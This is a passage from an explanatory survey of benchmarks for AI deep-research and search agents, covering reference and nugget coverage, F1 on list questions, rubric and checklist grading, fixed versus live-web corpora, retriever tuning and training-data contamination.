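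The search agent's document importance is 0.763 on the November set, about 29 times its earlier score, while its reference coverage fell from 0.165 to 0.078. The 0.763 could be an error, because Patel and colleagues describe document importance on the November set as broadly low. If the agent had DeepScholar-ref's document importance of 0.054 instead, its overall score would be 0.29 and it would fall behind.

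Patel and colleagues also emphasise that no system in the June results exceeds 31% overall. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, gave a limit of 19% "across all metrics". DeepResearch has the same nugget coverage, reference coverage and document importance in both versions, so the limit rose because the paper summarises the scores differently, not because the systems improved. The 31% limit doesn't hold for every dataset, since the o3 search agent's November scores give an overall figure of 42%.

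### Supplying the right references

A low nugget score can mean that a system didn't find the right papers or that it didn't use what they contained. To separate these causes, Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref the exemplars' important references instead of making it search. They also tried two commercial search services, Parallel and Tavily. The first three score columns are for the version that uses GPT-4.1 and Claude, and the last is for the version that uses only Llama 4.

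| Source of the papers | Reference coverage | Document importance | Nugget coverage | Nugget coverage with Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv search | 0.152 | 0.009 | 0.307 | 0.241 |
| Tavily search | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.327 | 0.229 |
| Parallel search | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.444 | 0.265 |
| Important arXiv references supplied | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.487 | 0.316 |
| All important references supplied | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

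Reference coverage was bound to reach 1 once the system received and cited the papers on the grader's list. Nugget coverage, the more informative result, rose from 0.307 to 0.528 when the system had all the important references, but the text still lacked 47% of the facts.

Poor searching therefore explains only part of the loss. The choice of model also made a large difference, since the Llama 4 version reached only 0.350 with the same references. The TREC system from Irankhah and colleagues showed a similar limit when given the correct nuggets.

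The system's writing may not account for all of the missing 47%. Some of the exemplar's facts may come from its less important references, which the system did not receive. Others may concern how the new paper differs from earlier work, which its authors know better than anyone who has read only the abstract. Still others may be in the body of a cited paper but not in the extract the system read.

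The Parallel result shows that a system can find more of the facts without finding more of the important references. Switching from arXiv search to Parallel raised nugget coverage by 14 points, well over half the gain from supplying all the important references, but barely changed reference coverage. Parallel may have returned other papers with the same facts, or longer extracts. Reference coverage alone is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a system found the necessary information.

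### Finding and using references in 2026

Newer models have been no better at finding the references human authors chose, at least with simple search tools. In *RWGBench*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 100 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. The model received each paper's title, abstract and introduction, and up to 50 search results from a collection of 1.09 million papers. In the best of eight set-ups, it cited 17.8% of the human authors' references. DeepResearch's 18.7% is not directly comparable, because DeepScholar-Bench counts only important references.

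The search accounted for most of the missing references. In one set-up, the 50 search results contained an average of 18.2% of the references in the human list, and GPT-5.5 cited 17.5% of the references, mostly by citing almost every result. Only about one in ten of its citations matched the human list, which implies roughly 40 citations per section. An agent that follows leads from one paper to another might find more than these searches did.

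Full research agents do only a little better. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers agents find with the papers experts cited. An agent using o3 found 20.92% of the experts' papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.14%, mainly because the agents listed more papers, which lowered their precision.

Xie and colleagues also repeated the experiment with supplied references. GPT-5.5 then cited 97.1% of them, compared with 17.5% when it had to search in the same set-up. But its similarity to the human section hardly changed, either in structure (0.605 to 0.609) or in how it used citations, such as for background or contrast (0.363 to 0.354). Having the right papers evidently doesn't make a model use them as the human authors would, though a different use isn't always a worse one.

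Their results also show why a high organisation score is weak evidence of good research. As judge, GPT-5.5 gave the sections it had written without search an average writing score of 0.720, compared with 0.525 for the human sections. GPT-5.5 may score its own style higher, but a model can still write a clear, well-structured section without finding any sources.

### One author's choice of sources

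A related-work section reflects its authors' judgement, and other experts might cite different papers for the same purpose. For the paper *DRESSing Up LLM*, GPT-5.5 cited none of the human authors' references, but it scored 0.984 out of 1 on a "soft" measure from Xie and colleagues that gives credit for papers on similar topics.

However, soft recall is generous. For each human reference, it takes the best match among all the system's citations, and a paper that neither supports nor contradicts the reference gets half credit, so a long list of loosely related papers could score well. GPT-5.5's averages of 0.78 to 0.88 suggest that many of its sources were reasonable alternatives, but not that they were as good as the human references.

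Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, question the human citation lists. They gave an LLM judge the full text of 250 computer-science papers and asked it to rate the relevance of each cited work from its title and abstract. The judge rated 51% of the human citations at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% for lists of the same length from the best automated search methods. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct collaborator.

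That doesn't mean half of the human citations were poor. Researchers often cite the work that introduced a standard method or piece of software, and its abstract may have nothing to do with the new paper's subject. The judge also looked for much the same topical similarity that the automated methods use to rank papers, which favours those methods. Self-citations and citations of direct collaborators made up only 5% of the human citations, so they explain little of the gap. Sahu and colleagues studied whole reference lists, which probably include more citations to software and standard methods than a related-work section does.

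A good related-work section can cite different sources from the original, so Patel and colleagues filter for important references. They give a language model the new paper's title, abstract and related-work section, along with a description of one cited work. The model labels that work as essential or as one that a good section could omit or replace. Only essential references count towards reference coverage, so a system doesn't lose credit for replacing a minor citation with an equivalent one.

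The filter makes the metric fairer, but it can only remove references, not add an essential study that the authors overlooked. The model also labels references as essential after processing the authors' own account of the field, so its labels may reflect their priorities. Human experts agreed with only about two-thirds of these labels in the main check. Nugget coverage has no similar filter for facts that matter only to the authors' chosen angle.

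### Old and famous papers

Document importance uses a paper's citation count as a sign of its value. This favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, and papers in large research fields. If a court ruling last year changed how colleges pay athletes, the most useful study of its effects might have three citations, while an outdated textbook has thousands. An agent could lower its score by citing the new study.

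Patel and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that expert sections usually include many highly cited works. Because the formula uses medians, one famous paper can't dominate the score, and the cap means that a system gains nothing by citing more popular work than the exemplar does. These limits matter because citation counts are very uneven. The exemplars' references average 478 citations, but the median is 31. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this unevenness makes citation counts difficult to use as a measure of importance.

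It's also unclear how many citations a typical reference has in the paper's calculation. One table gives 647.5 as the median citation count for references on arXiv, while the text gives 647.6 as the mean and 36 as the median. DeepResearch's score of 0.124 would correspond to a typical source with roughly 80 citations if the median is 647.5, or roughly four if it is 36. A source with 80 citations is fairly established work, so the two medians lead to very different conclusions about how well the system searches.

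### What an abstract leaves out

An abstract of about 200 words may not mention all the methods, datasets and debates that the related-work section covers. If an economics paper compares college athletes with unpaid interns, but its abstract mentions only the athletes, a system has no reason to look for research on internships, even though the exemplar may contain nuggets about it.

Patel and colleagues tested whether the wording of the query affects the results. They had a language model rewrite each abstract as a two-sentence summary and as a single research question, then reran the main systems with each version. Systems' scores with either version correlated at 0.95 or higher with their scores with the abstract for organisation, nugget coverage and reference coverage. For document importance, the correlation between scores with the abstract and with the research question was lower, at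 0.707.

The test shows that most comparisons between systems stay the same when queries are shorter. It can't establish whether abstracts contain enough information, because both replacements came from the abstract and couldn't add anything missing from it. Correlations could also be high if every system missed the same references.

Other studies suggest that more information about the paper would give only limited help. When Xie and colleagues included the introduction, GPT-5.5 still found fewer than a fifth of the references. Sahu and colleagues' search system reads the whole paper and follows citations from one work to the next. Its best version placed only 9.6% of the paper's references among its first 20 results, but 51.9% among the first 1,000 and more than 80% among the first 10,000. An agent that can collect thousands of candidates may therefore find most of the references and still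 fail to select the 20 or so that the authors cited.

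## Grading complete lists and open-ended reports

Some questions have one complete list as their answer, unlike a related-work section, which has no single correct list of sources. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on such questions, with 900 prompts from 17 fields. One prompt is to list every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Some of the other prompts have a single answer or several parts.

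Expert annotators wrote the prompts and tied them to a fixed date or data source so the answers would not change. Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the annotator's answer. If the results differed, the team worked out whether the answer or the reviewer was wrong and dropped the question if it was ambiguous. This check is especially important for lists because an agent loses credit for a correct item that the annotator missed.

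### Precision, recall and F1

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each item in the agent's list with the reference list and accepts different wordings of the same item. The main score, F1, combines precision and recall, which here count list items:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent must list the football clubs that spent more than a certain amount on players' wages in 2022, and the reference list has 10 clubs. The agent returns 8, of which 6 are correct. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. The table compares this answer with three others.

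| Answer | Clubs returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Partially correct |
| The agent stops too early | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | Partially correct |
| The agent pads the list | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Correct with extraneous answers |
| Complete list | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fully correct |

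A fourth category, fully incorrect, is for answers with no correct items. The padded list and the first answer have the same F1, so a tester needs precision and recall, or the categories, to distinguish them.

An agent can also raise its F1 by guessing. If the first agent adds a ninth club, its F1 rises to 0.74 if the club is correct and falls to 0.63 if it is wrong. On average, the agent gains from any guess with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The share of fully correct answers is a stricter measure, because one wrong club makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

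In one clear case from OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* results, the agent stopped too early. The question was which universities appeared in three QS rankings for 2021, and the correct list has five. The agent never searched separately for the ranking of US universities and returned only Harvard and Yale, with 55% confidence. That answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4.

An agent can avoid committing to an answer by padding its response with extra ones. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. This counts as a failure because the question has a single answer.

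Other errors occur after a successful search. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists in a library's catalogue but did not remove those who had held a particular professorship. On another question, it found a spreadsheet that apparently contained all the data, but stopped after reporting that it couldn't open the file. Many of the questions name their data source, so a low score may reflect poor filtering or arithmetic as much as poor searching.

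### DeepSearchQA results

The table shows some of the first results, from January 2026.

| System | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | Correct with extraneous answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 66.5 |

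GPT-5 completed more lists than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but had a lower F1 score, because it more often returned no correct items. Which model is better depends on whether the reader can use an incomplete list, and an auditor who needs every case may not be able to.

The Gemini agent answered 67% of questions fully correctly with one attempt and 86% with eight, though the 86% may count every question that at least one attempt got right.

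F1 scores rose quickly in 2026. LLM Stats lists 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists 95.0 out of 100 for Kimi K3 in July. At that level, the best systems can differ only slightly in F1.

OpenRouter uses a harder setup where models read only excerpts from search results and get no credit for an incomplete or padded list. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 with the Parallel search engine scored 34.8% with one search turn, 58.0% with five and 77.0% with 25. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.7%, 59.4% and 73.6% with the same engine. The search limit therefore affects the ranking as well as the scores, although the gap at 25 turns is small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 5 had scored 89.0% on BrowseComp with 25 turns in OpenRouter's tests, so finding every item seems to be harder for it than finding one obscure fact.

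### Reports graded by weighted criteria

Many requests have no definite list to check. According to *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, most real deep-research tasks need open-ended analysis and human-like judgement. One way to grade the resulting reports is to write a separate rubric for each request.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per request. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them and revised them with the first, and a third made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours. The writers were experts in that they had a strong scientific or technical background and knew how to design tasks. They worked only on subjects they were familiar with, but weren't necessarily specialists.

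The criteria cover what the user explicitly requested, what a well-informed reader would also expect, how well the report combines its sources, its references, its clarity and whether it follows instructions. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark things an adequate report must contain. Negative weights are for errors, and −4 and −5 mark the most serious ones. The judge gives each criterion 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not:

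score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Here is an invented rubric for a report on college athletes' pay.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pay across at least two sports | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Explains the court rulings that changed the rules | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Discusses the effect on women's sport | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Is clear to a general reader | 2 | 1 | 2 |
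| States that colleges may not pay athletes at all (false) | −4 | 1 | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 14, so the report scores 5/14 = 0.36. Without the false statement, it would score 9/14 = 0.64. A nugget score would be the same with or without the error.

Of the three deep-research products that Sharma and colleagues tested, Gemini's scored highest with 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. Without partial credit, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Missing unstated expectations and failing to combine sources accounted for 45–50% of the failures. Missing an unstated expectation can be a search problem, since an agent that doesn't consider women's sport won't look for evidence about it. Failing to combine sources is mainly a problem of analysis and writing.

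### Checklists for questions whose answers change

A rubric that contains facts can go out of date. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking what a report covers instead of what it concludes. Its 100 tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours of human work, come from everyday life, business and academia. Many have a placeholder that the software replaces with the date of the test.

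The team surveyed users to choose the mix of tasks, and experts drafted the questions. Two deep-research systems then suggested points to clarify, such as the scope, and the experts revised the questions. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each question, and other experts checked and corrected the checklists.

One task is to write a report on the US electric vehicle market in the current year. Wang and colleagues' checklist includes an item on whether the report discusses the market's size, growth rate and segmentation. A report with the wrong market size can pass this item, because the checklist has no correct figure to compare it with. Separate checks cover contradictions within the report, claims without a source and citations that do not support their claims.

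GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the reports, and their scores are averaged. They also compare the depth of analysis in each report with that of Open Deep Research, an open-source system. The average in the table is the average of the four scores to its left.

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Claims linked to sources | Average | Depth comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
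| Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 | Baseline |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 28.4% |
| Deerflow+ (GPT-5) | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.3% |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 | 6.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 62.1 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 55.2% |
| o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 | 13.3% |

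Grok-4 Heavy covered the most checklist items but won only 6.1% of its depth comparisons. Deerflow+ covered the fewest items of any system in the table but won most often. Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems collect information well but analyse it poorly.

The three systems with the highest averages all ran on GPT-5, which had also drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges. This may have raised their scores, although GPT-5 was also a strong model at the time, and human experts had checked the checklists. The average also doesn't include citation accuracy. Open Deep Research, which had the highest average, made about 92 citation errors per report on market-analysis tasks, compared with 65 for GPT-5.

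### Criteria generated from Wikipedia

Writing criteria by hand is slow, so Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, generate them automatically. The benchmark has 144 requests and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per request:

1. A program starts from a Wikipedia article and follows its links for up to three steps. It keeps 50 articles at the first step and at most five from each article after that.
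2. Claude Opus 4.8 picks ten of the first-step articles that fit together as a research subject. Each of them, with the articles that branch off it, forms one research direction.
3. The model writes a broad request without listing the articles.
4. It writes one criterion for each link, on whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

If the starting article were about college sport, one direction might lead from athletes' pay to a lawsuit and then to the video game that caused it. The breadth score gives all ten directions equal weight. The depth score measures how far the report follows such chains and gives more weight to the best-developed ones. A report that describes the video game but omits the lawsuit gets less credit for the game. The overall score for a request is the geometric mean of the two scores, √(breadth × depth).

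Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, with 57.0% overall, 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 followed with 51.0%, o3 Deep Research with 49.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 47.8%. A score of 57% isn't necessarily poor. Few readers would want a report that explains 300 relationships, and the agent has to guess which ones count.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it followed a fixed procedure and could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia. The procedure may explain part of the improvement, but the criteria also come from Wikipedia, so an agent that reads nothing else has an advantage. The benchmark therefore measures how much of Wikipedia's account of a subject an agent includes, which isn't quite the same as how well it researches the subject.

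### Scoring a report against another report

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to give every report a high mark when they grade it on its own, so their judge grades each report alongside a reference report. The 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, come from people with a doctorate or senior practitioners in 22 fields.

For each task, the judge model sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes criteria for each. It then scores both reports on every criterion and combines the results:

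final score = report's score / (report's score + reference report's score)

If a report gets 7.2 and the reference gets 8.0, the final score is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 0.474, usually written as 47.4. A report that matches the reference's score gets 50, and one with twice the reference's score gets only 66.7.

This formula makes differences look small. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 46.98 and Perplexity's 42.25, a gap of less than 5 points, but these scores imply that the judge rated OpenAI's reports about 89% as highly as the references (0.4698 / 0.5302) and Perplexity's about 73%. Du and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of the absolute scores.

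The reference reports came from Gemini's deep-research product in April 2025. The same product scored highest in the first results, with 48.88, and a Gemini model was the judge, so a shared style could have favoured it. The references are also old, so a score above 50 shows only that the judge rated a newer system's report above one from an early 2025 product.

### Reports from news in four languages

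The TREC 2025 RAGTIME track grades reports with nuggets instead of a rubric. Systems search about a million news stories in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, and write a report in English with citations (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). The stories date from August 2021 to July 2024.

Each request has a title, a description of the person making it, a statement of what they want to know and a length limit. In one example, an archaeologist preparing an expedition wants to know the theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. Eleven of the statements appear with two different descriptions of the person, so systems have to adapt the report to the reader. The limit is 2,000 or 10,000 characters, and the organisers cut off any text beyond it.

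For the short reports, NIST assessors do nearly all the grading:

1. They read documents that the systems cited or retrieved, and write down the useful facts in English.
2. They turn the important facts into questions with acceptable answers, an average of 16 questions per request.
3. They check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it.
4. They mark which questions each sentence answers.

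A fact counts only if every document cited for its sentence fully supports that sentence. This is stricter than TREC RAG, where an answer can get credit for a nugget without any valid citation. A report can therefore lose credit for a fact by adding a second citation that doesn't fully support the sentence.

A North Carolina State University run had the highest nugget coverage in the human grading, 0.232, but only 31% of its sentences were fully supported. The run with the best support, from the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence at Johns Hopkins University, had 64% of its sentences supported and a coverage of 0.178. An error in distributing the work left about a third of the citation checks undone, and GPT-5 Mini completed them, so these figures aren't entirely human judgements.

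#### Why questions and answers instead of statements

TREC RAG nuggets are short statements, while a RAGTIME nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two documents about the Statue of Liberty, one giving its height as 305 feet and the other as 93 metres. A list of statements might treat these as two facts. In the question format, both answer "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?", and a report needs only one.

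This is useful for news in several languages, where reports of the same event may use different units or give different figures. It also helps prevent one fact from counting twice, though that benefit may be smaller than Li and colleagues suggest, because the 2025 version of AutoNuggetizer also merges repeated statements.

When a nugget's question has several answers, an "or" rule accepts any one of them, while an "and" rule requires them all. Suppose the question is why a team went on strike, and the answers are unpaid bonuses and unequal pay. Under an "or" rule, a report that mentions only the bonuses gets full credit. Lawrie and colleagues used "or" for every nugget in 2025, so a report could omit one side of a dispute without losing points.

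### Choosing between rubrics and nuggets

Rubrics can reward qualities that nuggets don't capture, such as a comparison, a clear recommendation or a suitable style, and can deduct points for errors. Nuggets are easier to check, because the assessor can usually trace each one to a document. They also make it easier to score searching and writing separately, as TREC RAG did in 2026, because a tester can look for a nugget in the retrieved documents but not for a rubric criterion such as "weighs the costs against the benefits".

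The choice of writer can change rubric scores considerably. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten of their cases with Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the first version may have favoured Claude. Nugget lists have a similar weakness, as the large gap between human and automatic lists in TREC 2026 shows.

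Having a model revise human-written grading criteria can make automatic grading worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their criteria, agreement between the automatic judge and human graders fell from about 0.73 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion instead raised agreement by one to three points out of 100.

Long reports have more chances to meet a criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, the correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's products, so length accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in their scores. Sharma and colleagues think the correlation mostly reflects the extra information in longer reports, but they can't rule out a judge bias towards length. Scoring with automatic nuggets may reward length even more, as it did in TREC 2026.

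A strict length limit, as in RAGTIME, stops systems from gaining points just by writing more. Systems can still score well without using all the space. The organisers' own run averaged only 1,319 of the 2,000 characters allowed and had the second-highest coverage in the human grading.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, propose a compromise between expert and automatic rubrics. Experts compare pairs of reports on more than 5,000 requests and choose the better one in each pair. A model then learns to write rubrics that give the preferred report the higher score. This is cheaper than having experts write every rubric, and it bases the criteria on people's preferences. But the researchers removed reports with obvious factual errors before the comparisons, so the model learns little from the experts'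 choices about how heavily to penalise such errors.

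## Live web or fixed collection, and how answers leak

An agent's score also depends on where it searches. In BrowseComp and DeepScholar-Bench, agents search the live web, while in TREC RAG every team uses the same fixed collection of documents.

Testing on the live web is realistic because an agent meets the same outdated pages and broken links as any user. But nobody can repeat the test exactly, because pages change or disappear and search companies adjust their rankings without notice. Suppose a tester runs one agent on the question about *The Salt Ledger* in March and another in April, and the newspaper takes the author's obituary offline in between. The second agent may fail only because it ran later. Search companies also don't reveal how they rank pages, so a tester can't easily tell whether a good result came from the agent or the search engine.

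With a fixed corpus, every agent searches the same documents, and the tester can change the search engine while keeping everything else the same. The tester can also label the documents that contain the evidence and count how many each agent finds. But a fixed corpus leaves out most of the web, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

### A fixed collection for BrowseComp

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a fixed corpus for part of BrowseComp. OpenAI's questions come with answers but no list of supporting pages, so the team had to find those pages first:

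1. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3, which searched the web for pages supporting each clue. It returned nothing usable for 124 of the 1,266 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages. They dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was impossible to download or its address was invented.
3. Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the documents together answered the whole question. If the documents fell short, the students searched for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.
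4. To add misleading documents, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and collected the pages that Google returned for them.

For *The Salt Ledger*, the supporting documents would include the obituary and the translator's page on the parliament's website. The misleading documents might be about other pharmacists who wrote novels.

The corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 supporting documents, 2.9 of which contain the final answer, and about 76 misleading ones. A document can count as containing the answer without stating it. For example, if a question asks how many papers a researcher has published, a page that lists all seven papers qualifies.

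As a check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, and it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. Human annotators reviewed the questions it missed and concluded that the documents contained the answers, so nearly all the questions are answerable from the corpus. Questions were more likely to drop out if o3 couldn't find their evidence or if the evidence was on sites that block downloads. The remaining questions are therefore not a random sample of BrowseComp, and scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

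### The same agent with a better search engine

Chen and colleagues then gave each agent two search engines in turn: BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings as vectors. Each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches with BM25 | Searches with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
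|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 23.23 | 21.74 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 25.93 | 23.97 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.67% | 42.89% | 19.45 | 18.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 11.22 | 10.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 10.35 | 8.67 |

With the better retriever, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 14 points and it made 1.5 fewer searches per question. It found 79% of the supporting documents, up from 62%. Accuracy more than doubled for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

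The choice of search engine can reverse a comparison between agents. When both use the same search engine, gpt-oss-120B beats GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 with the better retriever scores 35.42%, while gpt-oss-120B with BM25 scores 28.67%. Most published BrowseComp results come from developers using their own search engines, so comparing those results can rank the agents wrongly.

A good retriever is of little help to an agent that rarely searches. Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of the questions when given the supporting documents, but only 10.36% when it had to find them with the better retriever. It averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to search.

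The 512-token limit also lowered scores. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%.

### Keyword queries

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, traced much of BM25's weakness in these results to its settings and the length of the documents. They tested five retrievers on the same questions, using two small open models as agents. They also cut the documents into 2.77 million passages of at most 250 words. The table shows the accuracy of one agent, gpt-oss-20b, with four of the retrievers.

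| Retriever | How it compares texts | Whole documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Exact words | 25.9% | 57.2% |
| SPLADE-v3 | Weighted words, including related ones | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| ColBERTv2 | One vector per token | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | One vector per text | 42.1% | 41.7% |

BM25 went from last place on whole documents to first on passages, partly because of how agents write their searches. They tend to use keywords, names and quoted phrases. One agent looking for a football match searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`. BM25 suits such queries because it rewards exact matches, whereas many neural retrievers were trained on questions in ordinary language. When Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite the agent's searches as full questions, the neural retrievers found more.

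The other reason is document length. In a common form, BM25 adds up this value for every word in the query:

rarity of the word × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The setting k₁ controls how much repeated words count, and b controls the penalty for long documents.

Suppose an obituary of average length contains "lighthouse" five times, and a page ten times as long contains it 20 times. With the settings Chen and colleagues used (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4), the fraction is 0.85 for the obituary and 0.83 for the long page, so they score almost the same, although the long page uses the word much less often for its length. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, the fractions are 0.33 and 0.17, so the obituary scores twice as high.

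Those second settings raised the agent's accuracy on whole documents from 25.9% to 50.6%. Meng and colleagues warn that they chose these settings using the test questions themselves, so the result may overstate BM25's performance. Settings that had worked well on a different collection raised accuracy to 44.3%, which gives a fairer estimate of the improvement.

Reordering the results helped too. When a 3-billion-parameter model reranked the first 50 passages from BM25, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.9%, and searches per question fell from 31.0 to 27.6. That accuracy is close to the 70.1% GPT-5 reached with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In TREC 2025, by contrast, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's reranker made almost no difference to its answers. Reranking probably mattered more here because the agents saw only five passages per search, so the order determined which ones they read.

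A fixed corpus does not make a test fully repeatable. Chen and colleagues measured 34.6% for gpt-oss-20b with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever. Meng and colleagues measured 42.1% with the same model, retriever and documents, and another team had already found 42.2%. The later teams ran the model with newer versions of the vLLM software, which probably explains the difference.

Step limits can also distort results. GPT-5.2 found 74.7% of the supporting documents but scored only 45.1%, because it reached the 100-step limit on 354 of the 830 questions and got no credit for them.

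### How well a collection represents the web

Supporting documents make up as much as 5% of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, far more than on the web. To test whether this affected their conclusions, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the corpus had 9.77 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better retriever fell from 10.36% to 7.11%, while its accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.49% to 5.42%.

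The better retriever stayed ahead, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the small corpus is adequate. But the retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check with only two weak agents, neither of which averaged more than two searches per question, so it provides little evidence about an agent like GPT-5.

Another approach starts with a corpus that wasn't built for the test. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes how Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapted BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, the much larger corpus from TREC 2026. They split each question into the steps that link its clues to its answer, and kept the question only if software, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirmed that ClimbMix supported every step.

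Developers also use fixed collections for training, since an agent may search hundreds of times in a single practice attempt. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) compared agents trained on local collections with agents trained on live search, testing both on the live web. Average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live search and 38.2% after training on local collections. Using local collections instead of live search reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for search results per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8.

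Earlier studies found that locally trained agents did worse on the live web. *DR Tulu 2* attributes its better result partly to the choice of documents. The team predicted which searches an agent would make and downloaded the pages those searches returned. Training on these pages worked better than training on Wikipedia alone. Agents trained with a weaker retriever also searched more persistently and did better on the live web than those trained with a stronger one.

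These results show that skills learned on a well-chosen local collection can carry over to the web, at least for the 4-billion-parameter model in the study. They don't show that tests on a local collection and on the live web would rank agents in the same order.

### How test answers reach a system

Contamination occurs when test answers reach a system through its training data or search results. A related problem is developers tuning a system on the test queries, even if they never see the answers.

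#### Answers from training

A model may answer a question without searching because it saw the question and its answer during training, or because it already knows the facts. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BrowseComp with no access to the web or to files, to look for benchmark information they had memorised in training. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions in one attempt. Open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's result as a sign of how much models now know, but a test without tools can't show whether that knowledge includes the benchmark's own answers.

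#### Answers found during the search

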